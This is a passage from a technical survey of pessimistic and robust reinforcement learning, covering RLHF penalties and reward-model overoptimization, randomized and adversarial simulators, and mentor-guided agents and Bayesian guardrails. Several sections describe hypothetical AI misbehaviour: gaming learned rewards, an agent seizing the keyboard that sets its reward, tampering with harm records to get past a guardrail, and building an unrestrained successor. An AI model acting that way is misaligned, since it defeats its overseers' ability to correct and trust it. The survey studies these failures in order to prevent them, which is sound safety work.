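Here φ is the policy's average feature vector, Σ measures how much the compared responses differ along each combination of features, and c sets the width of the confidence set. The small number λ keeps the penalty finite. The penalty resembles the one for linear MDPs, except for the reference vector v. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so without a reference the agent could face a huge penalty for uncertainty that affects every response equally. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

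The guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy, as in other offline problems. It also weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows. A response whose reward is lower by 5 wins only about one comparison in 149, so it takes many comparisons to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6.

### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

The pessimistic rule is hard to apply to a neural network, so RLHF usually penalizes KL divergence from the original model instead. Zhu and colleagues saw their theory as support for such penalties, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak.

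Let π₀ be the original policy, r̂ the learned reward and β the weight of the penalty. The best policy under a KL penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)

If the penalty is instead β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β}

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The first formula can multiply a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, while in the second the factor grows only linearly.

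In an example from the paper, the original policy gives a familiar response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 0.05%, and otherwise gives a worthless response. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then assign the value 1 to the wrong one. If it does, at β = 0.05 the KL policy gives that wrong response 96% of the time, while the chi-squared policy gives it 0.6% of the time and the familiar response 99.4%.

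Tuning β carefully would help here. At β = 0.14, the KL policy gives the familiar response 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated problem in which the KL penalty doesn't work well at any β.

The chi-squared penalty works better because it tracks how far the reward model's error can grow. Let ε² be the model's mean squared error on responses from π₀. The average error on responses from a new policy π is then at most

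√(C(π) ε²), with C(π) = E[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where the expectation runs over responses from π. This coverage coefficient equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the ratio, so making a response 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 instead of 1,000.

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating β log(π/π₀) as the reward. χPO replaces log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). χPO's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage.

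They tested both methods by training a language model with one billion parameters to summarize posts. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is not significant. χPO does better when training is long or the penalty is small.

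The theory also depends on the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out circular preferences. Real people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that without this model, data that cover one good policy are not enough, because the agent also needs to know how that policy compares with others that the data may not cover.

### Pessimism when choosing a response

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that for rewards between 0 and 1 the loss is at most about

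C/N + √(N ε²)

ignoring constants and logarithms, where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy used for comparison. A larger N makes a good response more likely to appear, but also an overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, each term is 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term reaches 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

Their alternative samples from the chi-squared policy. It first uses N responses to estimate λ, then goes through responses in random order and accepts each with probability (r̂ − λ)/(1 − λ), or zero if the score is below λ. A rare response with an inflated score is no longer certain to be chosen. If β is well chosen, the loss is at most about √(C ε²), or 0.03 in the example, and a larger N does not weaken this guarantee. Sampling from the KL policy in the same way could take about exp(1/β) responses instead of 1/β, or 485 million instead of 20 at β = 0.05.

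In tests on school mathematics problems, the benefit of pessimism depended on the reward model. With the smallest of four reward models and N = 8,192, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept N fixed.

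### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses they disagree on. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same data with different random seeds. A gold model with seven billion parameters served as the judge. They scored each response by the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some tests, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people.

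With best-of-N sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped labels, compared with the average single model. Taking the ensemble's minimum or penalizing its variance prevented overoptimization in both cases, but taking the mean did not when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty still needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

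Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles also correct more systematic errors. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks and fine-tuned each five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time in two of the three tasks. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining reduced overoptimization more than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models.

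Some failures remained because every model in the ensemble made the same mistake. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, those trained for general quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Suppose five models all overrate long answers by 2 points, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. On average, their mean score is 2 points too high and their minimum is about 0.8 too high. Taking the minimum had worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did worse than the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation, so it is not reliably the best way to use an ensemble.

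Later work supports both the benefit of ensembles and its limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on the average of n reward models approaches the best possible policy at a rate of 1/√n if the models are unbiased. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that varied pretraining does not remove shared failures. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which using ensemble disagreement to choose new comparisons worked no better than choosing at random.

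Ensembles also require more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less because their members share most of one network, but shared pretraining made members err together in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The measured gains also come from reward models with at most about three billion parameters, so they may not carry over to current systems.

### Worst cases over groups of prompts

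Some recent training methods also use a worst case but address a different uncertainty. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, train models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They sort prompts into groups by how often the model finds a correct answer in eight attempts, then solve

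min over θ of max over q of Σ q_b L_b(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L_b is its average loss on group b, and the adversary chooses the weights q_b. The adversary changes how much each group of prompts matters, while the reward for each answer stays the same.

In practice, the method gives more weight to groups with high recent losses. A separate version keeps the weights equal but gives harder prompts more attempts from a fixed total. Compared with standard training, the two versions raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by about 10% on average, on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These gains show that the two versions help with hard prompts, but not that they protect against a faulty reward. A problem with a wrong answer key would look permanently hard, so the adversary could give it more weight.

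## Training in randomized and adversarial simulators

A designer who trains a robot in simulation must also choose which conditions it practises in and how often it practises in each. Some of the simulator's masses, friction values and delays are wrong, and an agent that practises in only one version can come to depend on these errors. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot with its torso mass fixed at one value and found that it fell over when the mass was even slightly different.

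### One policy for many simulators

Domain randomization trains one policy in many versions of a simulator. As *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes, engineers usually first build a simulator and calibrate it against the real system. They then list the parameters that may still be wrong and choose a range for each. At the start of every training episode, a program draws a value for each parameter and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent does not see these values. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy over many episodes, and the engineers then run the policy on the real robot, often without further training.

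If λ stands for the parameter values and P_λ for the transition kernel they produce, the objective is

max over π of E[R(π, P_λ)]

where the expectation runs over the random draws of λ. This is an average, so a policy can do very badly in rare simulators and still score well. Suppose one simulated floor in ten is icy. A fast gait earns 10 on a dry floor and 0 on ice, while a careful gait earns 8 on both. The fast gait has the higher average, 9, so training favors it. The careful gait would win only if more than a fifth of the floors were icy. The sampling distribution therefore works like a Bayesian prior, whether or not the designer thinks of it as one.

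Randomization also helps agents that use cameras. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a vision network trained without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, compared with 6.5° and 7.8° for a network trained with it.

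### Learning the parameters during an episode

A policy without memory has to use the same compromise in every simulator. Memory can improve its return, because the robot's earlier movements provide information about λ. In the floor example above, an agent could test its grip with the first step, then choose the fast gait on a dry floor and the careful one on ice. If the test reduces the return by 0.5, the average return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 − 0.5 = 9.3, which is higher than either gait achieves alone.

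Since λ is hidden and fixed during each episode, this is a Bayes-adaptive problem whose prior is the sampling distribution. As in the meta-learning described earlier, the network never computes a posterior explicitly and only approximates the best policy.

OpenAI's robot hand showed signs of such learning. In simulated trials, the average time to flip the cube fell from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4 seconds for later ones. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, the next flips were slower and then sped up again. These flips were not as slow as those at the start, partly because the hand already held the cube in a good position, so memory explains only some of the improvement.

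The researchers also trained a second network to predict the cube's size and mass from the policy's memory. After a few seconds of handling, it predicted whether the cube was larger than average with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy for mass was only 50–60%, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that the policy stores less information about mass because mass matters less for turning a cube's faces.

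### Widening the ranges automatically

Narrow parameter ranges may exclude real-world values, while very wide ones can make the task too hard to learn from scratch. Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI introduced for the robot hand, starts with a single calibrated simulator and widens the ranges as the policy improves. At intervals, the algorithm sets one randomly chosen parameter to an edge of its range, draws the others from their current ranges and records the policy's performance. Once it has enough results for that edge, it moves the edge outward if the average performance is above an upper threshold and inward if it is below a lower one.

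The researchers first tested this by having the hand turn a block to a series of target positions. The table shows the average number of targets the hand reached, up to a maximum of 50, before it dropped the block or ran out of time.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

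Each policy had only ten real trials, but the difference is large. The first two policies did almost equally well in simulation, so their simulated scores did not predict that one of them would fail on the real hand. Manually set randomization ranges can also go out of date. An earlier policy's average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0 after changes to the hardware.

On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials. It used sensors inside the cube to track the faces, and with cameras alone it never completed a full scramble.

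The algorithm still relies on average performance. It tests one parameter at an extreme while the others vary at random, so it may widen all the ranges without ever testing a cube that is unusually large, heavy and slippery at once.

### Training on the worst simulators

EPOpt, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, maximizes the mean return over the worst fraction ε of simulators. This is the CVaR objective from the discussion of soft-robust methods, with the designer's sampling distribution in place of a posterior. In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst 10%. Because each simulator runs only one episode, a low return can result from bad luck as well as from difficult parameters.

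Training on the worst episodes from the beginning was unstable because the agent saw too few successes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all episodes for the first half of training. The table shows returns for the hopping robot across a grid of physical parameters.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 1,710 | 414 |
| All sampled simulators | 3,224 | 1,354 |
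| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Training on only the worst 10% of episodes lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing this to the worst 5% lowered both, perhaps because each update then used only about 12 episodes.

The policy also coped with a range of torso masses when only friction, damping and inertia had varied in training, though less well than when mass had varied too. If the initial distribution is far from the truth, the agent can update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. In one test, it found a good policy after 11 episodes in the target environment, whereas ordinary learning from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. The target was a simulation from the same family, which makes the update easier than it would be with a real robot.

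### An opponent that applies forces

Instead of listing the parameters that might be wrong, a designer can train a second agent to disturb the first. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, treats modeling errors as unexpected forces. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. The objective is

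max over μ of min over ν of E[Σ r(s, a, f)]

where the agent's policy μ picks the action a, the adversary's policy ν picks the force f, and the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Training alternates between the two. The agent improves for some rounds against a fixed adversary, then the adversary improves against the fixed agent.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points. RARL policies generally performed better than ordinary ones when the robot's mass or the friction changed. On two of the five tasks, the best RARL policy also did better with no disturbance. For example, a two-legged running robot had a return of 5,444 with RARL and 5,093 with ordinary training.

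The designer has to limit the adversary's strength, because an adversary that is too strong can always make the agent fail. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary may learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. An agent trained against a single adversary can also adapt too closely to it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to brace against a particular wind and may lose its balance when the wind stops. In its experiments, policies trained against a population of adversaries were more robust than policies trained against one, which new adversaries could exploit.

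### Robustness to the wrong action

Another way to limit the adversary is to let it interfere only with the agent's actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposes two versions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α. In the noisy version, the executed action is always (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. The probabilistic version resembles a sudden push, while the noisy version resembles a steady force, such as extra weight.

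Suppose a short route takes three steps along a cliff edge, and the adversary takes control at each step with probability α = 0.1. It steps off the cliff whenever it gets control, so the agent survives the route with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The action-robust agent may therefore prefer a longer route away from the edge. An ordinary planner in a simulator with no slipping would calculate no risk of falling on the short route.

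The probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a convex, rectangular uncertainty set and always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the noisy version may require the agent to randomize. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that the probabilistic set is closely related to total variation sets. Replacing an action with probability α moves at most α of the next-state probability, so every resulting kernel lies within a total variation ball of radius α. The ball also contains kernels that no replacement could produce, such as one that sometimes sends the agent over the cliff from open ground far away.

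For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues prove that a form of policy iteration converges to the optimal value. In each round, the agent finds its best policy against the current adversary, then the adversary moves part of the way towards its most harmful reply. With neural networks, they replace the first step with about ten small agent updates per adversary update, and they describe the result as a heuristic. This heuristic beat ordinary training on most of their simulated robots, even without disturbances. It did worse at balancing a pole on a cart, possibly because even an adversary with α = 0.1 was too strong for that task.

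### Impossible tasks and how regret avoids them

Giving the adversary control of the whole environment makes this problem worse. If it builds mazes and its reward is the negative of the agent's return, its best strategy is to wall off the goal. Every policy then gets zero return, so the agent learns nothing. Maximizing the worst-case return has the same flaw, since one impossible maze in the set gives every policy the same worst case.

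Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by rewarding the adversary for regret. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, called the antagonist, alongside the one the designer wants to use, called the protagonist. In each round, the adversary builds an environment and both agents play several episodes in it. The estimated regret is

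best return of the antagonist − average return of the protagonist

The antagonist and the adversary learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 minus 0.01 for each step. In an impossible maze both agents earn 0, so the regret is 0. If only the antagonist reaches the goal, the regret is 0.9 for a 10-step maze and 0.5 for a 50-step maze. The adversary therefore maximizes regret by building the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the regret falls and the adversary has to build a harder one.

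Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the maximum regret yields a policy that succeeds at every solvable task, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap in value between success and failure is larger than the variation within either. Suppose every success is worth between 9 and 10 and every failure between 0 and 1. A policy that fails at a solvable task then has a maximum regret of at least 8, while one that succeeds at every solvable task has a maximum regret of at most 1, so minimizing the maximum regret rules out the first policy whenever the second exists.

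In Labyrinth, a maze designed by people, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization. In a harder maze, also designed by people, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. In a test with a hopping robot, once a return-minimizing adversary could apply forces as strong as the agent's own, it drove the agent's reward to zero, while PAIRED kept the task solvable.

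The theory assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly do as much harm as they can, but it may never do so. If the antagonist also fails at a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building similar mazes. Low regret also does not guarantee a high return, as the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action showed. Researchers have since tested whether regret-based training reduces goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

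### What the training guarantees

The possible parameter values define an uncertainty set, with one kernel for each λ. This set is not rectangular, because each parameter affects many states at once, so planning against it can be NP-hard. Checking a finished policy on a grid of values is practical for only one or two parameters. With many parameters, random training episodes may also miss the worst combinations. With ten independent parameters, for example, the chance that all of them fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in a given episode is one in ten billion.

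RARL's adversary, by contrast, can choose any allowed force in each state, so the game corresponds to an s-rectangular robust MDP. This model suits gusts and pushes, but it is too cautious for an unknown but constant mass because the adversary can push the robot left in one state and right in the next.

Even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, gradient training can stop at a local optimum. The adversary's training can too, as with RAMBO's model, so a policy that performs well against the adversary it trained with may still fail against a stronger one.

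Averaging does give a weak guarantee if one of the simulators is accurate. Suppose there are N equally likely simulators, and define a policy's loss in each as the best possible return there minus the policy's return. No loss can be negative, so the loss in the accurate simulator is at most N times the average loss. With 100 simulators and an average loss of 2, it could be as high as 200. Memory helps because an agent can use it to work out which simulator it is in, which lowers its average loss.

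*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that, for uniform randomization over N simulators, an earlier bound on the gap between simulation and reality grows as N³ log N. Going from 10 to 100 simulators multiplies this bound by 2,000, though the actual gap may be much smaller. The paper attributes the rapid growth partly to uniform randomization ignoring data from the real system. Offline domain randomization instead fits the sampling distribution to recorded real data before training, so that most sampled simulators are plausible but still vary.

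### Comparisons on shared tasks

The papers behind most of these methods used different tasks and disturbances, so their results are hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) points out that earlier test suites either had no robustness tasks or covered a narrow range of them. In *RobustRLlib* (2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues extended *Robust Gymnasium* and compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones under 220 altered conditions in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. A score of 100 usually represents an expert or a well-trained policy.

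Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. For the walking and running robots, these changes ranged from 10% to 40% in gravity, body shape or motor strength. Domain randomization used changes of at most 10% when training these robots, so most of the tests were outside the training range.

Part of the robust methods' advantage comes from the learning algorithms they build on. When Chen and colleagues compared each method with its underlying algorithm, domain randomization and RARL scored 6.6 points higher on average. Three offline methods that train on predictions from generative models scored 9.8 points above the average standard method but only 2.5 points above their underlying algorithms, and the confidence interval for the 2.5-point gain included zero.

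No method did best under every kind of change. Domain randomization did best when the physics changed or the robot acted with a delay. A method that trains against false sensor readings did best when sensors or actions were disturbed. When several changes happened at once, the strongest online method and the strongest offline method both fell below half their normal scores.

Policies trained with domain randomization can also score well but behave unsafely. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomization succeeded about 99.6% of the time but exceeded the limit on strain to the arm's joints in every episode. SPiDR also trains in randomized simulators, but it has an explicit safety constraint and adds a penalty where the simulators disagree about what will happen next. It succeeded just as often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

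## Pessimistic agents that ask for help

Some mistakes are permanent, and cautious planning alone can't always prevent them. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and points out that no agent can be sure of a high reward without further assumptions. One solution is a mentor, a person or trusted policy that chooses the action when the agent asks.

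### A pessimist with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent of this kind. Its world-models are more general than MDPs, because the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history. The agent may never see the same situation twice, and the environment never resets. The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of models and updates this prior by Bayes' rule.

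At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a fixed fraction β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models, where values are discounted returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A familiar policy is worth 0.5 in all of them. A new policy is worth 0.9 in every model except the third, where it is worth 0. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and picks the new policy. With β = 0.9, it also considers the third and picks the familiar one.

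Such an agent would rarely explore by itself, so it also learns from the mentor. It keeps a second posterior, over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step it samples one world-model and one mentor policy and calculates the value of following that policy in that model. The agent defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the sampled value is 0.8 and the worst-case value is 0.5, the agent defers 15% of the time. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

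Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to an error that tends to zero. As long as the mentor's policy seems more valuable than its own, the agent keeps asking and sees where the mentor's actions lead. Models that remain probable must predict those results correctly, so the agent learns to do as well by itself. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, although the total number of questions may grow without limit.

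The agent does more than imitate its mentor. Suppose the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns ½. At any level of pessimism, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event is any condition that a program can check from the history and the latest action, within chosen limits on time and memory. For each such event E, the agent's set contains a model μ_E that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations before E therefore don't change the ratio of μ_E's probability to the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is among the models the agent considers, and any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks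 another plan, or defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The true model's probability can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to a fraction δ of its prior value is at most δ. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. If that is one in a billion, 99% confidence requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Designers don't have to define the event, but they need to know roughly how hard it is to check.

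The theorem doesn't rule out the agent repeating something the mentor has already caused. It also covers only an action's immediate effects. "This action will eventually cause E" is a separate event, which may be too hard to check within the limits.

Cohen adds an informal argument about rewards in a forum post, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). Two models may fit the agent's experience equally well. Rewards depend on how satisfied the operators are in one model, and on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard in the other. An agent that believes the second model has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects little reward from seizing it, because doing so would leave the operators dissatisfied.

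### What the guarantees assume

The true environment has to be one of the agent's models. A designer could include every computable environment, since these form a countable set, but no computer could then calculate the posterior exactly. Infra-Bayesianism, described earlier, weakens the requirement on the true environment by letting a hypothesis leave part of the environment unspecified.

True rewards also have to stay above some positive minimum. Otherwise the agent's worst-case value might keep returning to zero, and the agent would keep deferring. Cohen notes that this would invalidate only the performance results, not the safety theorem.

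The mentor has to avoid disasters but need not recognize them in advance. The theorem's guarantee does not apply if the mentor causes one. The performance result is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent and the mentor starting from the agent's current situation. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful by this standard, since the mentor could do no better from there.

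Cohen concedes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust, and that it might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah commented on the post that an agent with a safe β may end up always deferring. The algorithm is also intractable except with very simple sets of models. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case by having an adversary search for a simple model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. Like the adversaries in simulator training, this one could miss the worst model.

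### An average with a very bad possibility in it

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect without taking a minimum. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent maximizes its average return over all models and defers when its expected value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, p = 0.2% is enough to make it defer.

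After a long run of good rewards, the agent assigns a low probability to such a collapse in familiar situations. But models in which rewards collapse the first time an event happens still have substantial probability if a short program could detect the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit therefore doubles the L required. Unlike in the 2020 theorem, the level of caution required does not depend on the environment's complexity.

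They also prove that in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor would from the same point. To achieve this, the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, less and less often but for longer stretches. With the settings in the proof and γ = 0.99, mentors would still control about 70% of steps after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion.

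This agent isn't computable either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that designers might adapt existing neural network methods to approximate it, but they leave experiments to future work. The agent also avoids beneficial events that no mentor has caused. Mentors may have to take over in a situation that the agent's earlier actions created. The agent could also build a successor that lacks its restraint.

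### When an agent has to keep asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that does not use a posterior over world-models. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances over all rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes any of these chances, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

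The agent can apply the mentor's answer for one input to similar inputs under an assumption called local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor would do at another input instead of the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round changes by at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs.

Even so, an agent can be almost certain to meet catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is split into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. With the constant set to 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes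 about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of survival is about 0.001%, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is sufficient, for example, that the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated. With two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions.

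The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks the mentor for help at random times to update the weights. It draws a policy according to the weights and also asks if the mentor has never chosen that policy's proposed action at a nearby input. Learning the weights keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs keeps each mistake from being too dangerous. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds with questions tend to zero. The designer sets a stricter standard of familiarity for a longer run, so this result doesn't mean that an agent becomes safer as it runs.

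### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets, where the agent also has to earn reward. Regret now compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. An agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven therefore has regret of nearly T.

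The proof treats any departure from the states the mentor would have reached as a possible catastrophe. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in general must therefore keep the total departure below some small R. Its regret is then at most about R per step, or RT over T steps. Since R tends to zero as T grows, the average regret does too.

Progress can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a state, regret and the number of questions over T steps both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, halving the guaranteed limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question takes about four million times as many steps. The algorithm also needs an exact measure of how similar two states are, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

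This agent is cautious because it asks the mentor when it has no similar case to rely on, not because it plans for the worst case. It learns what the mentor would do, and doesn't model the environment, consider what Nature might do or even observe its rewards. It therefore doesn't have to search for a worst model, but unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it has no way to find a plan better than the mentor's. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can outperform a safe but imperfect mentor when there are finitely many states and hypotheses.

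*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers agents that have no mentor but can abstain and receive a known safe reward. If every input is far from anything familiar, such an agent has no safe way to discover when acting is better than abstaining, and its average regret need not tend to zero.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory as a guard

A system can also apply pessimism only to safety, by checking the actions another agent proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that keeps a posterior over theories of the world and rejects an action if any plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

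A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. In the earlier example with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, α = 0.1 keeps the first three. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of harm under the third theory and a 0.1% chance under each of the others. The probability-weighted average is about 2%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the average, but reject it if it used the plausible theory with the highest chance of harm.

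If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true risk. The guarantee doesn't require independent data, so it holds even while the agent's behavior changes.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a repeated choice among ten actions with unknown average rewards, where an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the episode. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it missed many dangers. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average. The prior covered 1,024 equally likely reward vectors, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005, which is small enough to make the guardrail overcautious. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open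 problem, along with computing the posterior and finding the most cautious theory efficiently.

The records of harm may also be wrong. While the records are accurate, the theory that predicts actual harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, so a small enough α keeps both. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. Once tampering succeeds, the false records are evidence against the true theory.

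### Why an imitation of a safe policy may not be safe

As described earlier, a limit on KL divergence from trusted behavior may not protect against errors in a learned reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies another problem, which is that the limit usually keeps the agent close to a learned imitation of the trusted person rather than to the person.

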